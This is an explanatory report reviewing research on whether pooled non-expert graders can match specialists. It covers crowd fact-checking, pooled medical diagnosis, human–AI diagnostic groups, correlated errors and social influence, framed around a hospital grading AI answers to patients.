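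This comparison favors the crowd, because it is easier to agree with the average of three fact-checkers than with any one of them. We can correct for this by using the correlation formula to compare the crowd and a third fact-checker with the average of the other two. The third fact-checker would have a correlation of about 0.69 and a crowd of 22 about 0.63. The crowd came close even though its members had not read the articles, but it probably did not outperform a professional.

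When Allen and colleagues used only laypeople with above-average political knowledge, they needed about half as many to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement. With 26 people per article, however, a knowledgeable crowd did not do significantly better than an ordinary one.

*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) concluded that ordinary users cannot identify false news effectively in real time compared with professionals. *A Modest Ox* (2021), by coauthors Sanderson and Tucker, explains the results. The researchers sent each of 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites to professional fact-checkers and about 90 American adults, and collected verdicts within 72 hours of publication. A single fact-checker agreed with the other fact-checkers' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Ordinary crowds stayed below 63%, and crowds of people with high political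 knowledge reached 64%.

More complex ways of combining the answers narrowed the gap but did not close it. The two best machine-learning methods, one using 25 ordinary people and the other using ten people with high political knowledge, reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a fact-checker on the same articles. The fact-checkers did only internet research for the study, and Sanderson and Tucker expect the fact-checkers would have done better with their usual methods, such as calling sources.

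Sanderson and Tucker suggest three reasons for the different results. Allen and colleagues included articles from mainstream publishers, which ordinary people seem to be better at judging. Many of their articles were months or years old, so there had been time for the facts to become clear. Their graders also saw only the headline and opening, while Godel and colleagues sent people the full article. Because the studies differ in all three ways, nobody can tell from them which difference mattered most.

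The choice of publishers is a plausible explanation. When only some articles come from reputable outlets, a reader who knows the outlets can judge many of the articles correctly. That knowledge helps much less when every article comes from a suspect site. AI answers to patients' questions resemble this harder case, because they all come from the same system and usually sound equally confident.

Both groups see crowds as an aid to professional fact-checkers. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Community moderation and the new epistemology of fact checking on social media*. They consider programs in which a platform's own users check posts valuable, but no replacement for professionals.

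### Conditions that favored non-experts

In the studies where non-experts matched experts, each item was short and the answer was simple. Graders looked at a headline, a six-second clip or a single image, then chose from a few options or gave a number on a fixed scale. On the skin and ultrasound platforms, they also practised on items with known answers and received feedback. Graders in the Snow and Allen studies matched experts without such feedback, perhaps because most adults have years of practice reading headlines.

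The hospital's task resembles the image task in having only two options, "safe" and "unsafe", but is otherwise quite different. Students need ten minutes per answer because they have to consider every claim in it. They also can't find out whether they were right unless specialists mark some answers first. So eight app users matching a dermatologist on images is little reason to think that eight students can match a specialist here.

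The hospital could make the task more like the ones that worked by replacing the single verdict with specific questions. Students could check whether an answer mentions a dose, whether that dose agrees with the hospital's drug guide, and whether the answer tells the patient when to seek urgent care. They could practise on the 50 answers that specialists had marked for the test. This would work for dangers the hospital had thought to ask about, but an answer could pass every question and still be unsafe for a reason not on the list.

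## Pooled clinicians compared with individual specialists

Doctors diagnose a patient by listing the diseases that could explain the symptoms, with the most likely first, rather than by choosing from a fixed set of answers. This list is called a *differential diagnosis*. Several research groups have pooled such lists and compared the results with the diagnoses of single doctors, some of whom specialized in the disease in question. Most of the non-specialists in these studies were doctors in training or in another field, so they knew more medicine than the hospital's students would.

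### How to pool ranked diagnoses

The usual method scores each diagnosis as 1 divided by its rank on a doctor's list, so the first disease gets 1 point, the second gets 1/2 and the third gets 1/3. It then adds up each disease's points across all the doctors and ranks the diseases by their totals. The top-ranked disease is the group's answer.

Suppose three doctors read about a patient with sudden chest pain and breathlessness:

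| Disease | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in the lung | 2nd: 0.50 | 2nd: 0.50 | 1st: 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Pneumonia | 1st: 1.00 | Not listed | 2nd: 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Heart attack | 3rd: 0.33 | 1st: 1.00 | Not listed | 1.33 |
| Inflammation around the heart | Not listed | 3rd: 0.33 | Not listed | 0.33 |

If each doctor had voted only for a first choice, the vote would have been a three-way tie. The ranked lists break the tie in favor of a blood clot, because one doctor ranked it first and the other two ranked it second.

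The order of the diseases on each physician's list matters a good deal. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) pooled the lists from groups of nine physicians and checked only the disease at the top of each group's list. The groups were right 70.3% of the time with the 1/rank rule, but 62.3% of the time when every disease on a list earned the same number of points. A steeper rule, which gives second place a quarter of a point and third place a ninth, did about as well as 1/rank.

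Somebody also has to decide which names refer to the same disease. If one doctor writes "heart attack" and another writes "myocardial infarction", their points should go to a single entry.

### Groups of doctors against one specialist

Barnett and colleagues took their data from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors write up cases as exercises and other users try to solve them. The data covered 1,572 cases and 2,069 users, of whom 59% were doctors in postgraduate training, 21% were fully trained and 20% were medical students. A user or group counted as right if the case author's diagnosis was among the top three diagnoses they listed.

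In 166 of the cases, at least one user was a specialist in the relevant field, such as a cardiologist diagnosing a heart condition. Barnett and colleagues compared these 54 specialists with groups of doctors from other fields.

| Who diagnosed the case | All 1,572 cases | 166 specialty cases |
|---|---|---|
| One user (for specialty cases, a non-specialist) | 62.5% | 63.9% |
| One matched specialist | – | 66.3% |
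| Group of two (for specialty cases, non-specialists) | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Group of nine (for specialty cases, non-specialists) | 85.6% | 85.5% |

Two non-specialists together outscored one specialist by 11 percentage points, and nine together did so by 19. But individual specialists outscored individual non-specialists by only 2.4 points on these cases, and with so few specialists, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 74%. Any method that raised a non-specialist's score by a few points would have beaten them. The result is good evidence that pooling helps, but it provides little information about tasks on which specialists have a large advantage.

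The scoring also favored groups. Users could list one or more diseases. Suppose two doctors each name one disease and are independently right 60% of the time. Both diseases will be in the pair's top three, so the pair scores 84% without determining which doctor is right. Users listed more than three diseases on average, which limits this effect, but the 11-point lead for pairs probably overstates their advantage. Barnett and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that counted only each user's first choice and the group's top answer. Groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points, so the benefit of larger groups does not depend on longer lists.

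Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, object to how Barnett and colleagues matched disease names. A reviewer who knew the right answer merged different names for the correct disease but not different names for a wrong one. Suppose three doctors ranked the same disease first under the names "heart attack", "MI" and "myocardial infarction". The disease would get three points if it was correct, but if it was wrong, it would be split into three one-point entries, which the right answer could more easily outscore.

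To remove this bias, Kurvers and colleagues had a program look up every diagnosis in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical terms that lists synonyms. The program could match the correct diagnosis in 1,333 of the same 1,572 cases. Single users put the correct diagnosis in their top three 46% of the time on these cases, and groups of ten did so 76% of the time. Both figures are lower than those of Barnett and colleagues because the program accepted only exact matches, so a user who wrote "sleep apnea" got no credit if the answer was "obstructive sleep apnea".

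The gain from pooling was 30 points, compared with 23 in the earlier study, so the biased matching can't explain why groups did better. The matching may still overstate the benefit, because the program discarded about one in seven of the users' diagnoses when it could not identify them. A single user whose only correct entry is discarded is marked wrong, but in a group, another member may have entered the correct diagnosis under a name the program recognised.

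All of these were teaching cases. The people who wrote them usually knew the diagnosis from later tests, so the reference diagnosis is stronger than an opinion. But they also chose which findings to include, whereas a clinician seeing a real patient has to work out which facts are relevant. Editors checked that each case had enough information to reach the answer, and users could flag unclear cases for removal.

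### Groups of specialists

Barnett and colleagues compared a group of non-specialists with one specialist, so their study doesn't show whether a group of specialists would have done better still. Rinner and colleagues couldn't test this in the Vienna skin-image study either, because too few experts had seen each image for them to pool the experts' answers.

Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, made the missing comparison. They asked 74 dermatopathologists, who specialise in skin, and 113 general pathologists to sort skin biopsies into five categories, from harmless moles to thicker invasive melanomas. Each pathologist examined 48 of the 240 biopsies.

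The researchers then simulated second opinions. If the first two pathologists disagreed, a third decided between them, and if all three disagreed, the researchers used the middle category.

| Who examined the biopsy | Too severe | Too mild | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general pathologist | 6.1% | 46.7% | 52.8% |
| Three general pathologists | 2.9% | 47.1% | 50.1% |
| One dermatopathologist | 6.5% | 34.0% | 40.5% |
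| One general pathologist, then two dermatopathologists | 3.3% | 37.4% | 40.7% |
| Three dermatopathologists | 3.8% | 33.0% | 36.7% |

Three general pathologists did clearly worse than one dermatopathologist. Pooling their verdicts halved the number that were too severe, which suggests that those were mostly individual errors. It did not reduce the number that were too mild, which were far more common. On moderately abnormal moles, general pathologists chose too mild a category 68.6% of the time on their own and 72.2% in groups of three. Since most of them err in this direction, adding more general pathologists would probably make verdicts on these moles worse.

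The specialists' lead is partly due to the reference standard, which was the consensus of three experienced pathologists who also co-wrote the study. Dermatopathologists may have learned to draw the lines between categories where these three did. Piepkorn and colleagues also chose an unusually large share of difficult biopsies, so the error rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary practice.

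The two studies reached opposite results because specialists had a much larger advantage in one than in the other. On the teaching cases, specialists led other doctors by 2.4 points, and a second non-specialist added about 14. On the biopsies, specialists led by 12.3 points, and two more generalists added only 2.7. The hospital can estimate both the specialists' lead and the gain from adding graders by having a few students and specialists grade the same small set of answers.

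### When a group beats its best member

A group usually does better than its average member, but the hospital may also want to know whether it does better than its best one. If a specialist votes with two students, the students change the verdict only when they both disagree with the specialist. Let the specialist's accuracy be p and each student's be q, with independent errors. The students correct the specialist with probability (1 − p)q² and overturn a right verdict with probability p(1 − q)². The group is therefore more accurate than the specialist when:

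(q / (1 − q))² > p / (1 − p)

Adding two students to a specialist helps only if the square of each student's odds of being right exceeds the specialist's odds. A specialist who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so each student needs odds above 3 to 1, which means accuracy above 75%. That is why the specialist in the earlier example did better alone than with two students at 70%. If the specialist is right only 80% of the time, students help once their accuracy exceeds 67%.

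In 2016, Ralf Kurvers and other researchers compared groups of doctors with their best member, using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. They combined the diagnoses by majority vote or by adopting the most confident doctor's verdict. According to *Diagnoses*, a summary from Kurvers's own institute, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, groups outperformed their best member only if the members were similarly accurate. If their accuracy differed too much, it was better to rely on the best doctor. This was true for groups of different sizes, whether or not the best member was very accurate.

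Two studies from the year before had reported better results for pooling. *Combining Dermatologists' Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, found that three pooled opinions were enough to beat the best individual and that accuracy levelled off at about ten. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) found that pooling radiologists' readings of mammograms caught more cancers than single radiologists did, while recalling fewer patients without cancer. These results are compatible with the later one because doctors in the same specialty are often similarly accurate.

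*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) found the same pattern in images of the lower spine. Thirteen chiropractors and radiologists had examined 300 X-rays, 50 of which showed a serious abnormality, and fourteen had examined sets of 100 MRI scans. The study measured accuracy with *Youden's index*, which is the share of abnormal images a reader catches plus the share of normal images the reader clears, minus 1. A reader who catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.70, while random guessing scores 0.

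Kurvers and colleagues formed every possible group of three readers, used 70% of the images to identify the best reader in each, and compared that reader with the group's majority on the remaining images. The majority did better if the members' scores differed by less than about 0.17 on average. Scores of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 differ by 0.13 on average, so pooling those readers' judgments would be better. Scores of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30 differ by 0.27 on average, so using the first reader alone would be better. The cutoff is approximate, since all the groups came from the same few readers, and it could differ for other tasks.

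A hospital that has not tested its graders can't know which one is best, so pooling is the safer choice. For the spinal X-rays, the researchers simulated 250 groups of each size, and every group beat the average of its own members.

### Consultations and referrals

Doctors in practice have to gather the relevant facts before making a diagnosis. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, examined two British experiments that included this step. In one, 260 general practitioners worked through nine written cases on a computer and could request more information. In the other, 30 general practitioners saw twelve actors playing patients in a mock consulting room.

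The researchers formed groups of three to nine doctors and took the most common diagnosis as the group's answer. On average, the groups were more accurate than individual doctors in both experiments, and larger groups were more accurate than smaller ones. Choosing the most confident doctor's diagnosis helped little or not at all, and choosing the most senior doctor's lowered accuracy.

The averages don't show that pooling lowered accuracy in some cases. Without computer assistance, pooling improved accuracy in eight of the nine written cases but lowered it in five of the twelve cases with actors. Individual doctors were right 63% of the time in the written cases and 48% of the time with the actors. In hard cases, more doctors chose the same wrong disease, and pooling more of them made that disease more likely to be the group's answer.

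Some of the doctors had software that suggested possible diagnoses as soon as they entered the patient's complaint. In the written cases, one doctor with these suggestions was about as accurate as three doctors without them. In the actor cases, one doctor with suggestions was more accurate than even the largest groups without them. Pooling the diagnoses of doctors who had all seen the suggestions worked best in both experiments. It lowered accuracy in only two of the twelve actor cases. The hospital might similarly get more from giving each student a checklist of dangerous errors than from hiring more students, and it could do both.

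*Comparison of Diagnostic Recommendations from Individual Physicians versus the Collective Intelligence* (Khoong, Nouri and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to the hospital's problem because its cases came from real patients. The researchers took requests that primary care doctors had sent to specialists in endocrinology, gynecology or neurology, and asked physicians of any specialty what to do next. The reference was the set of steps that two specialists both recommended. The researchers had to drop 17 of the 52 cases because the two specialists had no recommendations in common, which shows how uncertain such a reference can be.

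For the remaining 35 cases, they pooled recommendations from a median of seven physicians with the 1/rank rule. At least one of the specialists' agreed steps ranked highly on 69% of the pooled lists, compared with 45% of individual lists. The pooled lists did no better than individual lists on the strictest measure, which required all the agreed steps to be at the very top (20% and 22%).

Potentially harmful recommendations, such as an invasive test or an unnecessary drug, also appeared in 54% of the pooled lists and 41% of the individuals' lists, a difference that could be due to chance. Combining seven people's suggestions creates more opportunities to include both good and dangerous ideas. Shantanu Nundy, a coauthor of both this study and the one by Barnett and colleagues, had previously worked for the Human Diagnosis Project.

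### Mixed groups of doctors and language models

The same pooling method can include diagnoses from AI models. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 text cases from the Human Diagnosis Project and more than 40,000 lists of diagnoses from physicians. They gave the same cases to five language models from 2023 and 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and asked each to rank the five most likely diseases.

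Each disease again scored 1/rank, but Zöller and colleagues multiplied the score by a weight that reflected how accurate its source had been on a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight, but all the physicians shared one because many of them had solved only a few cases.

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the five models together outperformed 85% of physicians on the cases those physicians had solved. Even so, adding one physician's list improved every model's accuracy. Mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models.

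A less accurate physician could improve a model because the two made different mistakes. The models left the right disease off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, most often in first place, and a group of five physicians did so in 55% to 65%. Individual physicians, in turn, missed the right disease in 49% of cases, and the models named it in 31% to 51% of those. When both were wrong, two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer than a model and a physician were. In a mixed group, the points for wrong answers therefore tended to be spread across several diseases, while the right disease received points from both physicians and models.

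Zöller and colleagues also tried medical students in place of physicians, and found that groups combining students and language models could outperform individual physicians and even groups of physicians. The hospital might therefore do well to add a language model to its panel of students. However, these students were diagnosing patients rather than checking AI answers for errors, and a fluent AI answer might mislead a student and a grading model in the same way.

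Physicians improved the strongest model the least, so they would probably add less to current models, which are much more accurate than those of 2023 and 2024. If a model misses 34% of cases and a physician knows the answer to a third of them, combining the two perfectly would raise accuracy by about 11 points. If a newer model misses only 10% and the physician still knows a third of those, the gain would be at most about 3 points. The real gain would be smaller in both cases, because the pooling rule cannot separate the physician's corrections from the physician's mistakes.

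## Why averaging cannot remove shared errors

Doctors and language models improved each other's diagnoses in the study by Zöller and colleagues because they tended to make different mistakes. Nine students from the same medical school are more likely to share mistakes. A short calculation shows how much error remains when the hospital averages their scores, and how little adding more students would reduce it.

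### The squared error of an average

Suppose the students score each AI answer out of 100, and each student's error has two parts. The first is a bias of b points, the same for every student and every answer. For example, b might be 6 if the students overrate fluent writing and all the answers are fluent. The second part varies from answer to answer, with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The second parts of any two students' errors have a correlation of r, called the error correlation.

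Averaging n scores leaves the lean at b, because everyone has the same lean. As in the earlier correlation formula, the variance of the average is the sum of all the variances (σ² each) and covariances (rσ² each), divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

The expected squared error is the square of the lean plus this variance:

expected squared error = b² + rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

Only (1 − r)σ²/n shrinks as the panel grows. This is the individual error, and b² + rσ² is the shared error.

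If students share a bias of 6 points and their errors are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 12, the average of n students has an expected squared error of 36 + 144/n. That is 52 for nine students and 37.4 for a hundred. An unbiased specialist with a standard deviation of 6 has an expected squared error of 36, so no number of students can beat the specialist. Averaging two such specialists with independent errors would lower it to 18. If the students' errors have a correlation of 0.2, their expected squared error can't fall below 64.8, however many students are averaged.

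The hospital could correct the lean by measuring it on answers with known scores and subtracting it from the students' scores on other answers. This wouldn't remove rσ², which comes from mistakes that students share on particular answers. They might all overrate one answer because it cites a famous journal and underrate the next because its tone is blunt, so no single correction would fix both.

The students' disagreement reflects only their individual errors. With a lean of 6, a standard deviation of 12 and an error correlation of 0.2, the average of nine students' scores would typically seem, judging by their spread, to be accurate to within about 3.6 points. The average's typical error is actually 8.8 points, because shared error moves all nine scores together without spreading them apart.

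### The effective number of graders

The *effective number of graders* is the number of independent graders who would carry as much information as the actual panel. The average of m independent graders has a variance of σ²/m, while the average of n correlated graders has a variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. Setting these equal and solving for m gives:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As the number of graders n grows, a panel becomes equivalent to about 1/r independent graders, where r is the correlation between any two graders' errors. If r is 0.5, a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than two independent graders. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived such limits and called them "remarkably low".

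| Error correlation | 3 graders | 9 graders | 25 graders | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 25.0 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The Mechanical Turk workers who scored headlines for Snow and colleagues had an error correlation of about 0.16, so ten of them were worth about four independent workers. The effective number does not include the lean b, so a panel with a large effective number can still be badly wrong.

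The derivation unrealistically gives every grader the same variance and every pair the same correlation. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, proved that when graders differ, the variance formula still gives the exact average variance across all possible panels of a given size. In that case, σ² is the graders' average variance and r is their average covariance divided by σ². Individual panels can do better or worse than this average.

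Diebold and colleagues applied the formula to a survey that has collected professional economists' forecasts for the United States since 1968. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the error correlation was 0.80 for economic growth and 0.58 for inflation. The survey has had about 40 participants since 1990. By the formula, 40 growth forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and the same number of inflation forecasts about 1.7. Economists share some of these errors because nobody can foresee sudden economic shocks. The hospital's students judge text already in front of them, so their error correlation may well be lower.

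The error correlation, r, determines how much a panel can gain from more members, but not how many members it needs to get most of that gain. Whatever r is, n graders achieve 1 − 1/n of the largest possible reduction in squared error. Two graders achieve half of it, five 80% and ten 90%. This is why Diebold and colleagues found that five to ten forecasters were enough to get most of the benefit for both growth and inflation.

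A panel may therefore gain more from adding a grader who makes different mistakes than from adding a more accurate one. Suppose a specialist's scores have an error variance of 1. Averaging them with an equally accurate colleague's scores reduces the variance only to 0.9 if the two graders' errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging them with the scores of a grader who has twice the error variance but makes independent errors reduces it to 0.75.

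### Hard items hidden in an average

Shared errors also limit majority votes. Suppose each student is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the answers, but only 30% of the time on the rest, which contain a convincing mistake. The students vote independently on each answer. Their average accuracy is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%, or 70%. If the hospital knew only this average, it would expect the majority vote of nine students to be right 90% of the time.

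| Students voting | Easy answers | Hard answers | All answers | Condorcet's prediction from the 70% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 80.4% | 90.1% |
| 25 | >99.9% | 1.7% | 80.3% | 98.3% |

A majority vote of nine students is right about 80% of the time. Accuracy peaks at 80.7% with thirteen students and then falls towards 80% as more are added, because a very large panel gets every easy answer right and every hard one wrong. A specialist who is right 85% of the time would be more accurate than any such panel.

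The hard answers make the students' errors correlated. If one student gets an answer wrong, that answer is more likely to be a hard one, so another student is more likely to get it wrong too. Over all 500 answers, the correlation between one student being right and another being right is 0.19.

The hospital could find shared errors by checking the students' accuracy on each test answer. If 18 students grade the same 50 answers and average 70% accuracy, their mistakes might be spread fairly evenly across the answers, or most of the students might misjudge the same ones. In the second case, adding students would make the hospital more confident in the wrong verdicts on those answers.

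### Shared training and misleading cues

Bang and Frith describe a mistake that doctors shared in the mid-twentieth century, when they sent large numbers of children to have their tonsils removed. A committee of Britain's Medical Research Council had already concluded in 1938 that doctors tended to do this routinely, for no particular reason and with no particular result. If nine of those doctors had graded an answer that recommended the operation, they would probably have approved it.

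Graders can also make the same mistakes because they rely on the same cues. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models each expert's opinion as a weighted average of several cues, plus random error. In this model, experts' opinions are more strongly correlated when the experts give the cues similar weights and when the cues themselves are correlated.

Graders who rely on different cues can still agree if the cues are correlated. Suppose one student judges answers only by how polished the writing is, and another only by the number of references. If polish and number of references have a correlation of 0.7, the two students' scores will too, apart from any random error. If neither cue has much to do with safety, their agreement is weak evidence of whether an answer is safe. Language models that learned from similar text can share errors in the same way.

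Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five facts to forecast how many pages it would sell in a year. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60, though the correlation between their errors could have been lower.

American football betting shows how one misleading cue can affect a whole crowd. Bookmakers set a *point spread*, the margin by which the favorite has to win for a bet on it to pay. If the spread is seven points and the favorite wins by three, people who bet on the underdog win. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) had fans bet more than $20,000 on professional games over a season, with spreads that put the favorites at a disadvantage.

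The crowd bet on favorites more often than on underdogs, even when the fans knew the spreads were unfavorable. Simmons later explained the likely reason on the research blog Data Colada. People first think about which team will win, which is usually the favorite, and they rarely talk themselves out of that impression after they consider the spread.

A majority vote would make this bias worse, as it does with the students' errors on hard answers. Shank's *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd* found that the favorite's share of wagers rises as more people bet on a game. But more popular games may attract more casual bettors, so this doesn't show that larger crowds cause the bias.

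The fans' bias grew over the season, even as they gained experience. Simmons and colleagues suggest that the way fans explained their wins and losses encouraged them to keep following their intuition. When the fans estimated how many points would separate the teams, instead of choosing a side against the spread, the crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate. Students deciding whether an answer is "safe" may similarly first notice how competent it sounds. The hospital could test whether they do better when asked what would happen to a patient who followed the advice.

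### Hearing other graders' views

Graders can also pick up each other's errors by comparing answers. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 144 students in Zurich, split into groups of twelve. Each student answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, giving five estimates for each question. They earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones.

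The students in each group answered two questions without any information about each other's estimates. For two more, they saw the group's average after each round, and for the last two they saw everyone's estimates. The researchers varied which questions were assigned to each condition, so that four groups answered each of the six questions under each condition.

The students already shared errors before they saw anyone else's estimates:

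| Question | True value | Median first estimate | Mean first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants per square kilometer in Switzerland | 184 | 130 | 2,644 |
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border, in kilometers | 734 | 300 | 1,959 |
| Zurich's population gain in 2006 | 10,067 | 10,000 | 26,773 |
| Murders in Switzerland in 2006 | 198 | 170 | 838 |
| Rapes in Switzerland in 2006 | 639 | 250 | 1,017 |
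| Assaults in Switzerland in 2006 | 9,272 | 4,000 | 135,051 |

All six medians were too low, and three were less than half the true value. The means were all too high because a few students gave enormous numbers. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured each group's accuracy with the *geometric mean*, which averages the logarithms of the estimates and so gives extreme values less influence.

When students saw each other's estimates, the estimates moved much closer together, but the groups' accuracy did not improve significantly. The small improvement was partly luck, because students who saw the inflated average raised their estimates, which happened to be the right direction.

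Seeing others' estimates also left the true value closer to the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues measured this by counting the estimates above and below the truth and taking the smaller number, which is 6 if a group of twelve is evenly split and 0 if everyone errs in the same direction. This number fell by about one. An outsider would have seen twelve students who agreed more and were more confident, though they were not collectively more accurate.

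Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that individual students' estimates had improved. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed, but argued that this was compatible with their result because of an identity called the *diversity prediction theorem*:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of the estimates

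For example, suppose three students score an answer 4, 6 and 8 out of ten, and its true score is 5. Their average is 6, with a squared error of 1. Their individual squared errors are 1, 1 and 9, which average 3.67, and the variance of their scores is 2.67. If they talk and all settle on 6, the average individual squared error falls from 3.67 to 1, but the squared error of the group's average is still 1. The hospital also loses the disagreement that might have prompted it to recheck the answer.

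Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that the Zurich students could not learn enough from numbers alone. They had undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania answer 16 questions, then discuss each one in groups of eight to ten in a 90-second online chat and answer again. Second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, whether the researchers paid students for their own accuracy or the group's. Students who worked alone did not improve significantly on any question.

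This is good evidence that discussion helps individuals, but weaker evidence that it improves the group's pooled answer. Gürçay and colleagues compared the errors of individual estimates, and those errors can fall just because the estimates move closer together, as in the example of the three students. Estimates did become less varied on most questions after discussion.

Other experiments measured the group's answer directly. Becker, Brackbill and colleagues (2017) asked people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal, and let them see some of the others' estimates. According to Northwestern University's summary of the study, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, group estimates improved when everyone had similar influence and got worse when influence was concentrated in a few people. Communication can improve a group's average if the members who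 know more change their minds less than the others.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) found exceptions even to this pattern. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks. When a few first estimates were far too high, groups did better if influence was concentrated in fewer people. A few wild guesses can badly distort a simple average, but the most influential person is unlikely to have made one. Groups did better with equal influence when first estimates had no such extremes. A panel that takes the median has less to gain from concentrating influence.

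These experiments all used numerical estimates, so discussion may not affect verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" in the same way. The hospital should have students mark each answer alone and save those marks before they talk. It could then let them discuss the 50 test answers, collect a second set of marks, and compare the majority verdicts from both sets with the specialists' answers.

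## Errors from lack of effort and errors from lack of knowledge

Two students approve an AI answer that recommends a dangerous dose. One skimmed the paragraph that gave the dose. The other read it carefully but did not know the dose was too high. The hospital receives the same wrong mark from both, but it would have to prevent the two mistakes in different ways.

An *effort-limited error* is a mistake the grader would have avoided with more time, care or motivation. A *knowledge-limited error* is a mistake the grader would make even with ample time and care, because they don't know enough. The hospital can reduce effort-limited errors by giving students more time, paying them for accuracy or adding students, since all nine are unlikely to skim the same paragraph. None of this helps if nobody on the panel knows the safe dose. The hospital then has to teach the students, give them a drug guide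 or hire a specialist.

Errors from lack of effort often differ between graders, while errors from lack of knowledge are often shared, but there are exceptions. Tired students may all take the same shortcut and approve anything that reads well. Students who know nothing about a topic may guess, and their guesses will differ. A high correlation between graders' errors therefore doesn't prove that the graders lack knowledge.

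### Four tests for a pilot

The hospital could look for both kinds of error when its eighteen students grade the 50 answers that specialists have marked.

| Test | Result that suggests too little effort | Result that suggests missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Give some students more time or a bonus for accuracy | Their accuracy rises | Their accuracy stays the same |
| Have students mark the same answers again later | They correct most of their mistakes | They repeat their mistakes |
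| Count which wrong options students chose | The wrong choices scatter | The wrong choices gather on one option |
| Explain the error in a sentence or two | The student sees it at once | The student can't tell whether the explanation is right |

All four tests need a reliable answer key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), auditors examined 152 cases from three sets of physics questions in which an AI model had apparently made a mistake. They blamed the questions or the automatic grading for 148 of these and the model for only four.

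If the hospital's specialists are wrong about an answer, students who mark it correctly will seem to lack knowledge by every test. They will choose the same "wrong" option as each other, choose it again on a second look, keep it when given more time, and reject the explanation. The specialists should therefore recheck any answer on which most students disagreed with them.

### More time or motivation

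More effort improves results on some tasks. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) found that people did better at proofreading and at spotting differences between images when their pay depended on their performance. Parts of the hospital's task are similar, such as comparing a dose in an answer with the one in a drug guide.

If a bonus has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the students may already be trying as hard as they can or may not care about a bonus of that size. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reviews early experiments in which higher pay did not improve crowdworkers' accuracy, and suggests that in some of them the difference in pay was too small to matter. Later experiments, on tasks where effort affects accuracy, did find an improvement, though one found it only among moderately engaged workers, not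 among those who were already very engaged or hardly engaged at all.

The hospital should decide at random which students get more time, because comparing students by how long they chose to spend can overstate or understate how much extra time helps. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, workers who spent longer generally did better. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an experiment in which people could question an AI model before answering, and found that those who asked more than once about a factual question were less likely to get it right, possibly because people ask more about questions they find hard.

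Extra time can also make graders more confident without making them more accurate. Recchia and colleagues showed non-experts long answers from GPT-4 and let them check the answers online. They became more confident in the answers after checking, even when the answers were wrong. So asking students whether the extra time helped is a poor substitute for checking how accurate their marks are.

Students also need the resources they would have in the real job. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, warns that people's scores can be artificially low if researchers make too little effort to get good work from them. It asks researchers to report how much time people had and what they could consult. If the hospital withholds the drug guide during its pilot, students may seem to lack knowledge they could have looked up in a minute.

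### A second look

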